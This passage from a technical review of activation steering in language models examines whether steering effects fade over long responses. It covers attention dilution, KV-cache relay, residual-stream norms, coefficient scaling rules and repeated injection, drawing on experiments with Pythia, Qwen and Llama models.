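The continuation mattered more. When Xiang shuffled its sentences, differences faded more slowly in the deeper layers, with exponents 0.09–0.18 lower in the upper half of Pythia-1b. This is possibly because coherent text gives the deeper layers relevant, recent tokens to attend to, while shuffled text leaves more attention for the prompt. If so, unsteered tokens may differ in how much attention they draw away from steered ones, which a simple token count cannot capture.

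In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured attention to the prompt fell as 1/t on average over 2,048 tokens, as expected from dilution, but varied by about 30% above and below that curve. Together with the plateau that Li and colleagues found in one deeper head, this result suggests that dilution describes some heads well and others badly.

### Direct reading and relay

Xiang then split the output of each attention layer in Pythia-160m into what a token collected directly from the prompt and what it collected from earlier continuation tokens (the relayed part). In the untrained model, the relayed part accounted for 73–97% of the difference remaining late in the text in the layers after the first, and it hardly faded in the deeper layers. Accordingly, untrained models retained differences longer than trained ones, with exponents of about 0.2–0.5.

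Relay weakened early in training, between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion tokens. Attention to the first token was still negligible then, so attention sinks cannot have caused the initial weakening. In the fully trained model, relay still accounted for about 40–56% of the late difference beyond the first layer. But the direct and relayed parts of that difference partly cancel, and each fades more slowly than their sum, so these percentages don't measure how much of the effect would remain if either part were missing.

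The count m of steered tokens misses some of the steering signal, because an unsteered response token can absorb part of that signal from the steered prompt and relay it to later tokens. The effect carried by the cache can therefore fade more slowly than m/n.

### Cancelling the dilution

If dilution causes the fading, restoring the prompt's share of attention should stop it. Xiang tested this by adding

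s · log(n / P)

to the attention scores between continuation tokens and the prompt, where n is the number of visible tokens and s sets the strength. At s = 1, this multiplies the weight of each prompt token by n/P before normalisation. In a uniform head, the P prompt tokens then have a combined weight of n against n − P for all the others, so the prompt's share is n/(2n − P). For a 30-token prompt, this is 52% after 300 tokens and stays near 50% from then on.

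The boost reduced exponents from 0.35–0.71 to 0.06–0.10 in the untrained Pythia-160m, which almost stopped the fading, and from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29 in the trained model. A version with a separate strength for each head reversed the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the model no longer worked normally.

A placebo applies the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation, which helps separate the effect of attention to the prompt from the general disturbance caused by the boost. The results below are for layer 11 of the trained model.

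| Strength s | Exponent, boost on prompt | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | unchanged | 0.65 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The boost on the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. Lowering the exponent to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6% with the prompt boost and by 10.3% with the placebo. The placebo still had some effect, which fits with relay, since the first tokens after the prompt have absorbed part of its content. The perplexity increase probably depends on the material. The continuations were unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompt could only worsen the model's predictions.

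The boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With s = 0.5, the share of responses entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In a larger Qwen model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the context but had the same average size. The share of the larger model's responses that mentioned the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to 56–69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

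### Language in freely written text

The theorem holds only when both prompts have the same continuation. In normal use the prompt affects the continuation, which is how the prompt's language stayed recognisable in the free-writing test described earlier. The classifier's accuracy of 81–84% was well above chance. When Xiang split responses to a single prompt at random, so that there was nothing to detect, accuracy stayed below 58–63% in 95% of cases.

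Every new sentence has to be in some language, so it renews the influence of the language used so far. A changed detail, such as snow instead of rain in the opening sentence, isn't renewed this way because later sentences need not mention the weather. The effect of early steering may persist similarly when it changes a property that each new sentence repeats.

### What carries over to steering vectors

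Xiang compared prompts and did not test steering vectors, but the dilution step of the proof also applies to steered tokens because it covers any set of positions. In a head whose scores stay between −B and B, m steered tokens receive at most m·exp(2B)/n of the attention, where n is the number of tokens the head attends over.

The rest of the proof probably also applies when steering stops at the end of the prompt. Steered and unsteered runs over the same text are identical below the injection and differ just above it only at prompt positions, which is how Xiang's argument starts. An injection after layer 13 of a 32-layer model leaves 19 layers to relay the difference instead of 32, so the bound would have fewer logarithmic factors. Rescaling also limits how much any one position can contribute through attention, however large the coefficient. A larger coefficient could then strengthen the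 effect carried by the cache at first, but could not keep it from eventually fading.

The measured exponents are a weaker guide to steering. A different prompt changes the keys and values in every layer, while an injection changes only those in the layers above it. Xiang's measure also gives equal weight to all dimensions of the residual stream after adjusting for their usual variation. Researchers choose a steering vector because it affects the output, so a small remnant of it might matter more than an equally small remnant of a changed word. The models were also small. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m, the first token gets 5–10% of the attention, compared with almost 80% in Llama 3.1 405B. A single-author study of models this size is not enough reason to expect an exponent of 0.6 in a large chatbot.

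Steering vectors may also differ from prompts in how they affect attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make models refuse requests or stop refusing them. At each step they ran the model without steering, saved all its attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. This made steering only 8.83% less effective on average across three models with 2–8 billion parameters. When they forced the model to use the unsteered value vectors instead, steering became 64% less effective. The refusal vector thus works mostly by changing what attended tokens contribute and has little effect on which tokens the model attends to.

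If this is true of other vectors, steered tokens would receive about the same share of attention as in an unsteered run, so researchers could estimate that share before steering. A written instruction, in contrast, can attract attention when it becomes relevant. However, Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, and they steered every token of both prompt and response, so their result does not isolate the effect carried through the cache. Attention to a steered prompt could matter more when the newest token is not steered.

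The theorem does not imply decay when every response token is steered, because each step introduces a new difference between the two runs. Dilution would favour steering in this case, since the unsteered prompt receives less attention as the response grows. A long unsteered insertion would reverse this. After a 1,000-token prompt and 1,000 steered response tokens, steered tokens make up 50% of the context, but if the user then pastes in a 3,000-token document, their share drops to 20%.

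Vitenko found that steering at paragraph breaks suppressed doubt through the 50th paragraph. A growing share of steered positions could explain this, but the result doesn't show that it did. The cache changed later tokens very little in that experiment, so the repeated injections and the text itself probably caused most of the suppression. A growing share may also do harm. Vitenko cites work in which editing the state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns, and suggests that steering only at paragraph breaks may have prevented this build-up. If steering at every token weakens within a single response, dilution of the steered positions cannot be the cause, because their share is rising.

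## Residual-stream norm, layer and coefficient

If steering at every token does weaken within a response, one possible cause is an increase in the norm of the residual-stream states, because a fixed vector changes a state with a large norm less than one with a small norm. The well-documented growth in norm is from lower layers to higher ones. Norm alone could make steering fade over a response only if norms at the same layer also grew from one generated token to the next, and the few available measurements show little such growth.

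### Growth over depth

Each layer adds an update u to the state h, and the squared length of the sum is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so the state's norm grows unless the update points far enough against the state. Addition alone therefore tends to increase norms, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a simple case where every update has length 1 and an independent random direction. The middle term then averages to zero, so the expected squared length after L updates is L. A state would be about 4 units long after 16 updates and 5.7 after 32. The next layer must write an update of similar length to change such a state much, so later layers in trained models tend to write larger updates. If every update is a fixed fraction of the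 current length, the norm grows exponentially.

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of a typical residual-stream state grows by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to almost a fivefold increase between layers 5 and 41. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports more abrupt growth in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report a larger increase in mean norm for Llama 3.2 1B, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at "layer 31". But that model has only 16 layers. They may have counted attention and feedforward steps separately, which would give 32, or the numbers may come from a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which they also studied. The plot they cite for the growth shows distances from an average state, not norms. Deriving a growth rate per layer from these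 two numbers would be unsafe.

### Norms along the response

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) has the most direct measurements of residual-stream norm by token position. At a fixed layer, the mean norm of generated tokens was nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models tested. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at the layer three-quarters of the way up each model.

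| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |

These percentages limit how much a trend in norm could matter. Even if all of the 12.5% variation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct came from a steady rise along the response, the last states would have only about 1.55 times the norm of the first, and a fixed vector would lose a little over a third of its relative strength.

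The evidence is still limited and comes mainly from one study, whose steering tests generated 128 tokens at a time. Detecting a slow drift over thousands of tokens would require separate measurements. The base model's norms varied far more once it generated text freely, which is another reason for caution.

The large variation in norm among prompt tokens comes mostly from the beginning of the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured a norm of about 593 for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B at layer 5. The norm stayed near that value until layer 20, then dropped to 248 at layer 27. In Mistral 7B, it plateaued at about 265. Both plateaus are roughly 14 times the typical norm of later tokens at the same layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a similar 11-fold spike at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B.

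The first token is usually the attention sink, and its large norm makes it hard to steer with a fixed coefficient. In Llama 3.2 3B, a steering vector of norm 20 would have about 47% of the norm of a typical middle-layer state but only 3% of the first token's. Steering the whole prompt therefore barely changes the direction of the most-attended token's state.

Early tokens with very large norms can also mislead a researcher who sets the coefficient from an average over the prompt. In a Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a mean norm of 1,577 over prompt tokens, including the formatting tokens at the start, and about 840 over response tokens. A vector of norm 1,000 is 63% of the prompt average but 119% of the response average, so it steers the response more strongly than the prompt average suggests. The norm drops between prompt and response rather than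 steadily within the response.

### Relative strength

Ferrando and colleagues describe two common versions of the rescaling that precedes each attention or feedforward step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With RMSNorm, and leaving out learned weights, the next step receives

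√D · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

where D is the number of entries in the state. Doubling both h and αv changes nothing in this expression. The next step sees only the direction of the sum, and that depends on the relative strength

ρ = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

and on the angle between h and v. If they are at right angles, the injection turns the state by an angle whose tangent is ρ. An added vector of length 10 is 50% of a state of length 20 and turns it by 27 degrees. It is only 5% of a state of length 200 and turns that one by 3 degrees.

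Two studies support this emphasis on direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It found that norms stayed within a narrow range and that behaviour depended on the state's direction, not its magnitude. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from a model's states. The classifiers did almost as well when every state was rescaled to length one, but barely better than chance when given only the norm.

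Raw coefficients therefore mean little without the residual-stream norm. At the layers that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steered, the mean norm was 1,577 in the Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 would be 0.6%, 1.3% and 29% of these norms, respectively. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that norms grow with model size.

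Some papers report relative strength alongside the coefficient. *How Far Can You Steer?* rescales the vectors for all behaviours to the same length m at each layer, measures the average length r of unsteered states there, and reports

η = |α| · m / r

Because r is an average norm, η is the relative strength for a typical state at that layer. At a token whose state has twice that norm, the relative strength is half of η.

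### Why growth over depth weakens steering without making it fade

After αv is injected, it remains in the residual stream while later layers add to it. Suppose a vector of length 10 is added to a state of length 20 at layer 13, and the state has grown to length 200 by the last layer. If the layers in between do not respond to the vector, its length falls from 50% of the state's length to 5% by the final prediction.

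But the injection changes the direction of the input to those layers, so their outputs change too. They may add more of v, convert it into directions that favour particular words, or add a component in the opposite direction. The final effect can be much larger or smaller than 5%.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares each layer's update with the existing residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. After an initial phase, updates in the first half of the model mostly pointed against the residual stream, which suggests they were erasing features, while those in the second half mostly pointed along it, which suggests they were strengthening features already there. Updates also became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model and stayed small until the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues did not test steering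 vectors, and they warn that a single angle between the update and the residual stream cannot show a layer erasing one feature while writing another.

Whatever the later layers do, growth over depth affects every steered token in much the same way. If they ignore the vector, its share at the last layer L is

‖αv‖ / ‖h(t, L)‖

In the example, the vector's share of the final state is 5% at both token 5 and token 500 if the final state's norm is about 200 at both. For the share to halve by token 500, the norm would have to be about 400 at that token. Growth in the norm across layers therefore explains why a vector may need a large coefficient, but not why the same coefficient would work at the start of a response and fail later.

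The same holds for the steering effect carried by the KV cache. Stored keys and values don't shrink as the response grows. The attention output could become a smaller part of the residual stream at later tokens, but that too would require the residual-stream norm to grow over token positions.

To test whether changing residual-stream norms cause the decay, a researcher could steer every token with a fixed coefficient, then repeat the run with a coefficient that scales with the norm of the current state. If the steering effect declines only in the fixed-coefficient run, changing norms are responsible, but if it declines equally in both, the cause is something else.

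### Early and late injection

An injection alters the cache only in the layers above it. In a 32-layer model, an injection after layer 5 can therefore change 27 layers of the cache at that position, while one after layer 28 can change only four. The earlier injection also leaves more layers for relay.

Injecting the steering vector at an early layer also leaves more layers that can amplify or erase its effect. A late injection avoids most of this processing and acts more directly on the current prediction.

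Csordás and colleagues tested how much each layer's computation affects later tokens. They skipped one layer at all tokens up to a chosen position and measured the change only at the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on those tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top. When they also counted the current token, the second-half layers mattered about as much for the output as the early ones. Most late layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction rather than prepare information for later tokens.

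This suggests that a late injection would leave a weaker trace in the cache than an early one of equal relative strength. However, skipping a layer removes that layer's normal output, whereas steering adds an unusual signal, which later tokens could still pick up even from layers they normally use little.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, offers a possible reason for the difference between early and late layers. In an ordinary transformer, each state must both store context for later tokens and predict the next one. Kim studied small models that give these jobs to separate streams. The storage stream kept information about the previous token through its last layer, while the prediction stream lost it in the later layers as it built the next-token probabilities. When one state does both jobs, predicting the next token may crowd out information that later tokens could use.

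The direction of the vector may matter as well as the layer. Guda rotated parts of the state during generation. Rotating the directions that varied most between prompts, after removing the one for the predicted token, changed the output immediately, while rotating the next most variable group changed it several tokens later. Two vectors with the same relative strength, added at the same layer, could therefore take effect at different times.

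A late layer is a reasonable choice when the program steers every generated token, since it renews the steering at each prediction. When steering stops before the response, steering at an earlier layer is more likely to affect later tokens. This is an inference from how the layers work, and layer sweeps rarely test it.

### Layer and dose sweeps

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested steering separately at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They took the average difference in states between models trained to prefer owls and the original model, and added it to the original model at every generated token. They scaled the vector to each layer's mean norm, so its relative strength was the same across layers. The "decay" in the title is the weakening of the owl preference over ten generations of models, each trained on number sequences written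 by the one before, and is unrelated to token distance.

At the highest steering strength, 93% of the residual-stream norm, the vector worked only in layers 21 to 28. When steered at layer 26, the model named an owl in 98.3% of 300 answers, but at the two neighbouring layers the rates were 80.0% and 51.0%. With random vectors, the rate was at most 3.7% at every layer.

This band is later and narrower than in other work. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best for Llama 2, and another group had steered the same Qwen model at layers 16 and 20. The task may explain part of the difference. The prompts asked the model to choose an animal, and the score counted answers containing "owl", so steering late layers towards that one word could raise the score. The steering was also very strong, which may have disrupted the computation when Vo and colleagues applied it in early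 layers. Weaker steering might have worked there.

They varied the steering strength at layer 26 with two other vectors, one contrasting owls with dolphins and the other contrasting prompts about owls with factual questions. Blinded graders judged how many of the answers mentioning owls had degraded.

| Relative strength | Owl–dolphin vector: named an owl | Of these, degraded | Owl–factual vector: named an owl | Of these, degraded |
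|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 69.7% | 10.3% | 67.3% | 23.3% |
| 70% | 96.0% | 42.9% | 65.7% | 96.6% |

Raising the strength to 93% lowered the rates to 93.7% and 13.7%, because text that had broken down no longer contained the word.

*How Far Can You Steer?* searched for the best layer and coefficient to steer each of seven behaviours in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, it tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then tested nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. It kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions and chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit.

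It then checked the chosen settings on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and the loss of accuracy stayed within the limit. The pass rate was 37.5% with a limit of one percentage point, 72.7% with three and 76.8% with five. The size of the behaviour change carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Accuracy was therefore less predictable than the behaviour change, and even very mild settings were not guaranteed to stay within the accuracy limit.

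These sweeps show where and how strongly a vector can change behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts. The main scores in *How Far Can You Steer?* compare the probabilities of two answers at a single position. Vo and colleagues generated up to 50 tokens, but they steered every token and scored the answer as a whole. The layer with the largest immediate effect might not be the one where the effect lasts longest.

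### Fixed, norm-scaled and angle-based coefficients

A fixed coefficient adds the same vector to every state. A norm-scaled coefficient, like Vitenko's, adds

c · ‖h‖ · v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length one and c is the chosen relative strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own state and tries values of c from 0 to 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* scales by the norm of the layer, which makes layers and models comparable but does not correct for differences between tokens.

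Those differences are modest in most generated text. If a fixed vector has an average relative strength of 50% and the standard deviation of the norms is 12.5% of their mean, the vector's relative strength is 44% when the norm is one standard deviation above the mean and 57% when it is one below. The spread is wider in Gemma models.

An angle-based coefficient instead aims for a chosen direction. Let a be the cosine of the angle between the current state and v̂, so a is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To bring it to a target γ, Aparin and Gaintseva add v̂ multiplied by

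α = ‖h‖ · (γ · √(1 − a²) / √(1 − γ²) − a)

The table compares the three rules on invented states. With the settings used, each rule adds a vector of length 10 to the first state.

| State before steering | Fixed, length 10 | Norm-scaled, c = 0.5 | Angle-based, γ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 20, cosine 0 | adds 10, cosine 0.45 | adds 10, cosine 0.45 | adds 10, cosine 0.45 |
| Length 200, cosine 0 | adds 10, cosine 0.05 | adds 100, cosine 0.45 | adds 100, cosine 0.45 |
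| Length 20, cosine 0.6 | adds 10, cosine 0.81 | adds 10, cosine 0.81 | subtracts 4, cosine 0.45 |

Norm scaling adjusts for the magnitude of the state. The angle-based rule also adjusts for what the state already contains, so once a response is firmly in Italian, it may add less or even steer in the opposite direction. A shrinking injection under this rule does not mean the steering effect is fading.

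Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its coefficients by the norm of the layer, and steering that had worked at layer 22 of the Gemma model produced incoherent text at layer 24. The residual-stream norm and the length of the added vector were both 2.5 times as large at layer 24, so the relative strength was unchanged. The paper attributes the failure to the increase in norm, but a better explanation may be that few layers remained to compensate for the added vector.

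A full-norm injection can also be far larger than any difference the model normally produces. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), norms at layers 22–24 ranged from about 244 to 391, while the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes had a norm of only 33 to 59. Setting c to 1 would have added a vector about seven times as long as that difference, so the paper uses the observed difference as the unit for its coefficient.

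Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether to restore the state's original length after steering. They compared two methods that reach the same angle at every token, but one restores the length and the other leaves the state longer. With strong steering, restoring the length raised perplexity much more and lowered scores on a general knowledge test. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the restored states 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the behaviour scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

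The state's length matters even though the next layer discards this length, because the unscaled state remains in the residual stream, and its length determines how much updates from later layers can change its direction. If a state starts at right angles to v, steering it to a cosine of 0.7 by plain addition makes it 40% longer and leaves its original content intact. Rescaling the state to its original length shrinks that content to 71% of its former size, so later updates can overwrite it more easily. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

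None of these comparisons measured how the effect changed with distance from the start of the response. If norms are flat along generated text, replacing a fixed coefficient with a norm-scaled one should make the steering strength more even across tokens but have little effect on how long the steering lasts.

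## Steering at every step or at regular intervals

When a program adds the vector at every step, the vector affects each new prediction directly, without relying on the cache or earlier text to carry its effect. The context around each addition still changes over a response, so the effect could fade, hold steady or build up.

### Arguments for each outcome

Steering might fade over a long response because the context can outweigh a vector of constant size. Each new token gives the model more evidence about what kind of text it is writing, and that evidence may point away from the steered behaviour. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* reports experiments that steered the verb tense of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at every generation step. When the prompt asked for any sentence at all, 94% and 96% of the outputs had the target tense without breaking down. When the prompt contained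 worked examples and a sentence that called for a different tense, the best result was 73%. Opposing text therefore weakens steering, at least in short prompts. But a steered response mostly adds text that supports the vector, so it is unclear why opposition would grow as the response gets longer.

Steering at every step could also have a steady effect. It adds the same vector each time, and the activation norms of generated tokens are nearly constant, so the vector's strength relative to the activations stays about the same. If earlier injections have little lasting influence, each new one should have nearly the same effect as the first.

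The argument for build-up is that those traces may not be weak. The steered share of the context rises when the program steers every response token, and each steered word makes similar words more likely. Suppose an injection has an immediate effect of size 1 and leaves a remainder c(d) in the cache, felt d tokens later. If the program injects every s tokens and the remainders simply add, the effect at the nth injection is

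E(n) = 1 + c(s) + c(2s) + … + c((n−1)s)

Suppose an injection has an effect of 1 at its own token and leaves a remainder of c(d) = 0.1/d^0.6 after d more tokens, with the exponent in the range that Xiang measured for prompts. Steering at every token then gives a total effect of 2.4 after 100 tokens and 4.8 after 1,000, while steering every 25 tokens gives only 1.03 and 1.13. If the remainder instead started at 0.1 and halved with each further token, steering at every token would level off at 1.2. Real remainders don't simply add, and attention limits their total because its weights sum to one. The example still shows how steering at every token could build up while occasional steering with the same vector stays almost flat.

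### Injections at paragraph breaks

Vitenko's test of steering against self-doubt measures the effect at different positions in long answers. Qwen3-1.7B reasons at length before it answers, and it begins many paragraphs by doubting the previous step. To build a vector against this habit, Vitenko trained two helper models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that turns a description back into a state. Just before the model expressed doubt, the description usually predicted a check. Vitenko replaced that prediction with an ordinary next step, converted both descriptions into states and averaged the differences. During generation, the program adds this vector at layer 20 of 28 whenever the model ends a paragraph, with a relative strength of 1.

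The test of position used 120 questions and allowed up to 6,144 tokens per answer. Of these questions, 111 came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A paragraph counted as doubtful if its first sentence contained one of 13 English markers such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The table gives the share of doubtful paragraphs.

| Paragraph in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
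| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The steered figures don't rise toward the bottom of the table, so there is no sign that the effect faded. There is also no sign that damage accumulated, since repetition fell over the course of the steered answers and paragraphs stayed about the same length.

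A moderate change can go undetected when scores are this close to zero. A relative strength of 0.25 would be a better test because, in a separate run on 400 questions, it removed only 52% of the detected doubt, compared with 89% at full strength.

The markers are also all English. On competition problems, the model steered at full strength switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the count would miss any doubt it expressed in Chinese. Switching was probably rarer in the position test, which used mostly easy questions, but some of the zero counts may have missed checks written in another language or without a marker.

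Other experiments by Vitenko started steering late. On 200 questions where unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens, steering from the first paragraph break shortened them by 48.6%, and starting at token 1,024 shortened them by 44.2%. In another experiment, the model reasoned without steering until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row, typically after about 540 tokens. Steering from that point cut the remaining reasoning from 2,388 tokens to 588. The vector therefore works well after a long unsteered passage, without earlier injections to prepare the context.

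### Between one injection and the next

The flat figures in the table could mean that each injection has a lasting effect, or that each has a brief effect and the next one renews it. Vitenko tested this with teacher forcing on 789 steered answers to hard questions (1.93 million tokens). The model processed each answer twice, once with the vector added at the same paragraph breaks as before and once without it. Vitenko then calculated the ratio of each token's probabilities in the two runs.

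For the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after a steered break, the median ratio was 793, an increase of 6.7 in log-probability. The vector could affect every other token only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 of about 1.9 million were above 10.

A steady effect can therefore consist of many brief ones. In this case, the first word after a paragraph break often determines whether the model starts expressing doubt. The injection changes that word, for example from "Wait" to "So", and then has almost no further influence on the probabilities except through the word itself. The program injects the vector again by the next break, where doubt could return.

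A single injection can change this choice without earlier injections. In a smaller experiment, Vitenko took 200 points where the model had been about to write a "Wait" paragraph and added a vector once at each, at a relative strength of 0.25. Each vector came from an edited description of the state at that point. The share of continuations that began with doubt fell from 96.5% to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector.

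The median of 793 probably overstates the typical immediate effect. The model wrote these answers under steering, so the words after each break tend to be ones the vector favoured. The same comparison on unsteered text would probably give a smaller ratio. The ratios near 1 may partly reflect how predictable much of a mathematical solution is, since a token that already has a probability of 0.95 can't become much more likely.

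A more important gap is that the existing test does not isolate the cache's effect on expressions of doubt. These usually appear in the first words of a paragraph, but the first word after each steered break immediately follows an injection. The ratio for that word therefore combines the immediate effect of that injection with any effect of earlier injections through the cache. To separate the two, a researcher could steer the first 30 breaks, skip the 31st, and compare the probability of "Wait" there with a steered and a clean cache. The existing test shows that the cache barely affects ordinary words between breaks, which is weaker evidence about the words that open a new paragraph.

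The result is also weak evidence about steering at every token. Only about one token in 100 followed an injection in the cache test, and the position test was also sparse. In the invented example above, one injection every 25 tokens raised the effect by 13% after 1,000 tokens, while steering every token raised it almost fivefold. If there were 100 times as many of the small remainders in Vitenko's test, they could matter or still be negligible. Only a similar test with a densely steered cache would show which.

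### A trace that grows with the text

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, steered every token to mark a model's output with a hidden signature, and found a signal that becomes easier to detect later in the text. At each generation step, they added a random vector with 99.7% of its entries set to zero to the middle layer, and they generated up to 512 tokens. They then ran the same model on the text without steering and compared its states with the vector. The cache in this second run contained no steered states, so any similarity to the vector had to come from the text.

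The cosine between the states and the steering vector rose with token position, while the cosine with a vector not used to generate the text stayed around zero or below. Ardoin and colleagues also trained a small classifier to distinguish copies of the model steered with different vectors. Its accuracy was near chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a majority vote over all tokens identified the source of 99.1% of texts. It still identified 89.3% after another model paraphrased the texts, so the signature doesn't depend only on the exact words.

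The rise could occur even if the steering effect stayed constant rather than building up, because a later token can attend to more of the steered text. If every token carries an equally faint trace of the vector, the state at token 400 can combine 400 traces, 16 times as many as the state at token 25. If the noise in these traces is independent, averaging 16 times as many improves the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold. Ardoin and colleagues also point out that later tokens encode more context.

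A better test for growth would run the unsteered model on 50-token passages from different parts of the response, each without the surrounding text. If the model's activations matched the vector more closely on later passages, the steering effect on the text would have grown. The existing curves support only the conclusion that the trace of steering in the text doesn't disappear over 512 tokens while steering continues.

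The experiment also shows that a model can be steered at every token without losing text quality. News articles by Llama 3.1 8B received an average score of 0.70 from a text-quality classifier with steering, against 0.69 without it. However, Ardoin and colleagues steered gently, using a coefficient chosen to preserve quality, and they report that excessive steering often produced repetitive loops or incoherent text.

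### Collapse under continued steering

Such loops are the main evidence that repeated injections can do increasing harm. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues on seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse, where the model repeats itself, from truncation collapse, where the response ends too soon. Collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and either steering towards a behaviour or steering away from it could be riskier, so steering strength alone doesn't determine when the text breaks down.

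Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect. The later injections must therefore have contributed to the collapse, but this doesn't prove that each one had a larger effect than the one before. If every steered token had the same 0.2% chance of starting an endless loop, 18% of responses would have collapsed after 100 tokens and 63% after 500. To test for build-up, a researcher would need to measure what fraction of the responses still intact at each position collapse soon afterwards. If that fraction rose with position rather than staying steady, it would mean that something is accumulating.

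In the summaries studied by Braun and colleagues, strong steering first made the model invent facts that fitted the steering target, especially for sentiment. At higher strengths, the model got stuck repeating words tied to the steering direction, such as the toxic keywords mentioned earlier. This repetition suggests that the generated text contributes to the damage, because once such a word appears, both the context and the next injection make another more likely. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

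*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation that provides a much longer test. Llama 3.2 3B continued a Joseph Conrad novella from its own output, writing passages of up to 150 tokens with only the most recent 10 to 100 passages as context. A vector separating calm scenes from stormy ones steered every generation step. The target intensity followed an artist's ratings of the original novella, and the program set the layer and coefficient based on the current target. A linear classifier trained on the artist's ratings scored the result.

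The runs ranged from 32 to 8,464 passages, or up to about 1.3 million tokens. Across all of them, the rank correlation between the target and the measured intensity was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If steering had gradually stopped working, the longest runs should have scored clearly lower. This is limited evidence about the cache, though, because the context for each passage came from the text of earlier ones, and the program probably rebuilt those cache entries without the vector. If so, any build-up across passages would have to come through the text.

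Damage did pass from one passage to the next in this way. In the runs of 529 passages, an AI judge classified 65% of the steered passages as degenerate because they drifted from the story, became incoherent or lapsed into chatbot replies. It also classified 50% of the unsteered passages as degenerate, so much of the damage came from feeding the model its own output. In a separate test without any intervention, 82% of continuations were clean when the ten preceding passages were clean, compared with 28% when all ten were degenerate. A steered response that starts to break down may therefore keep getting worse even if the vector's effect is constant.

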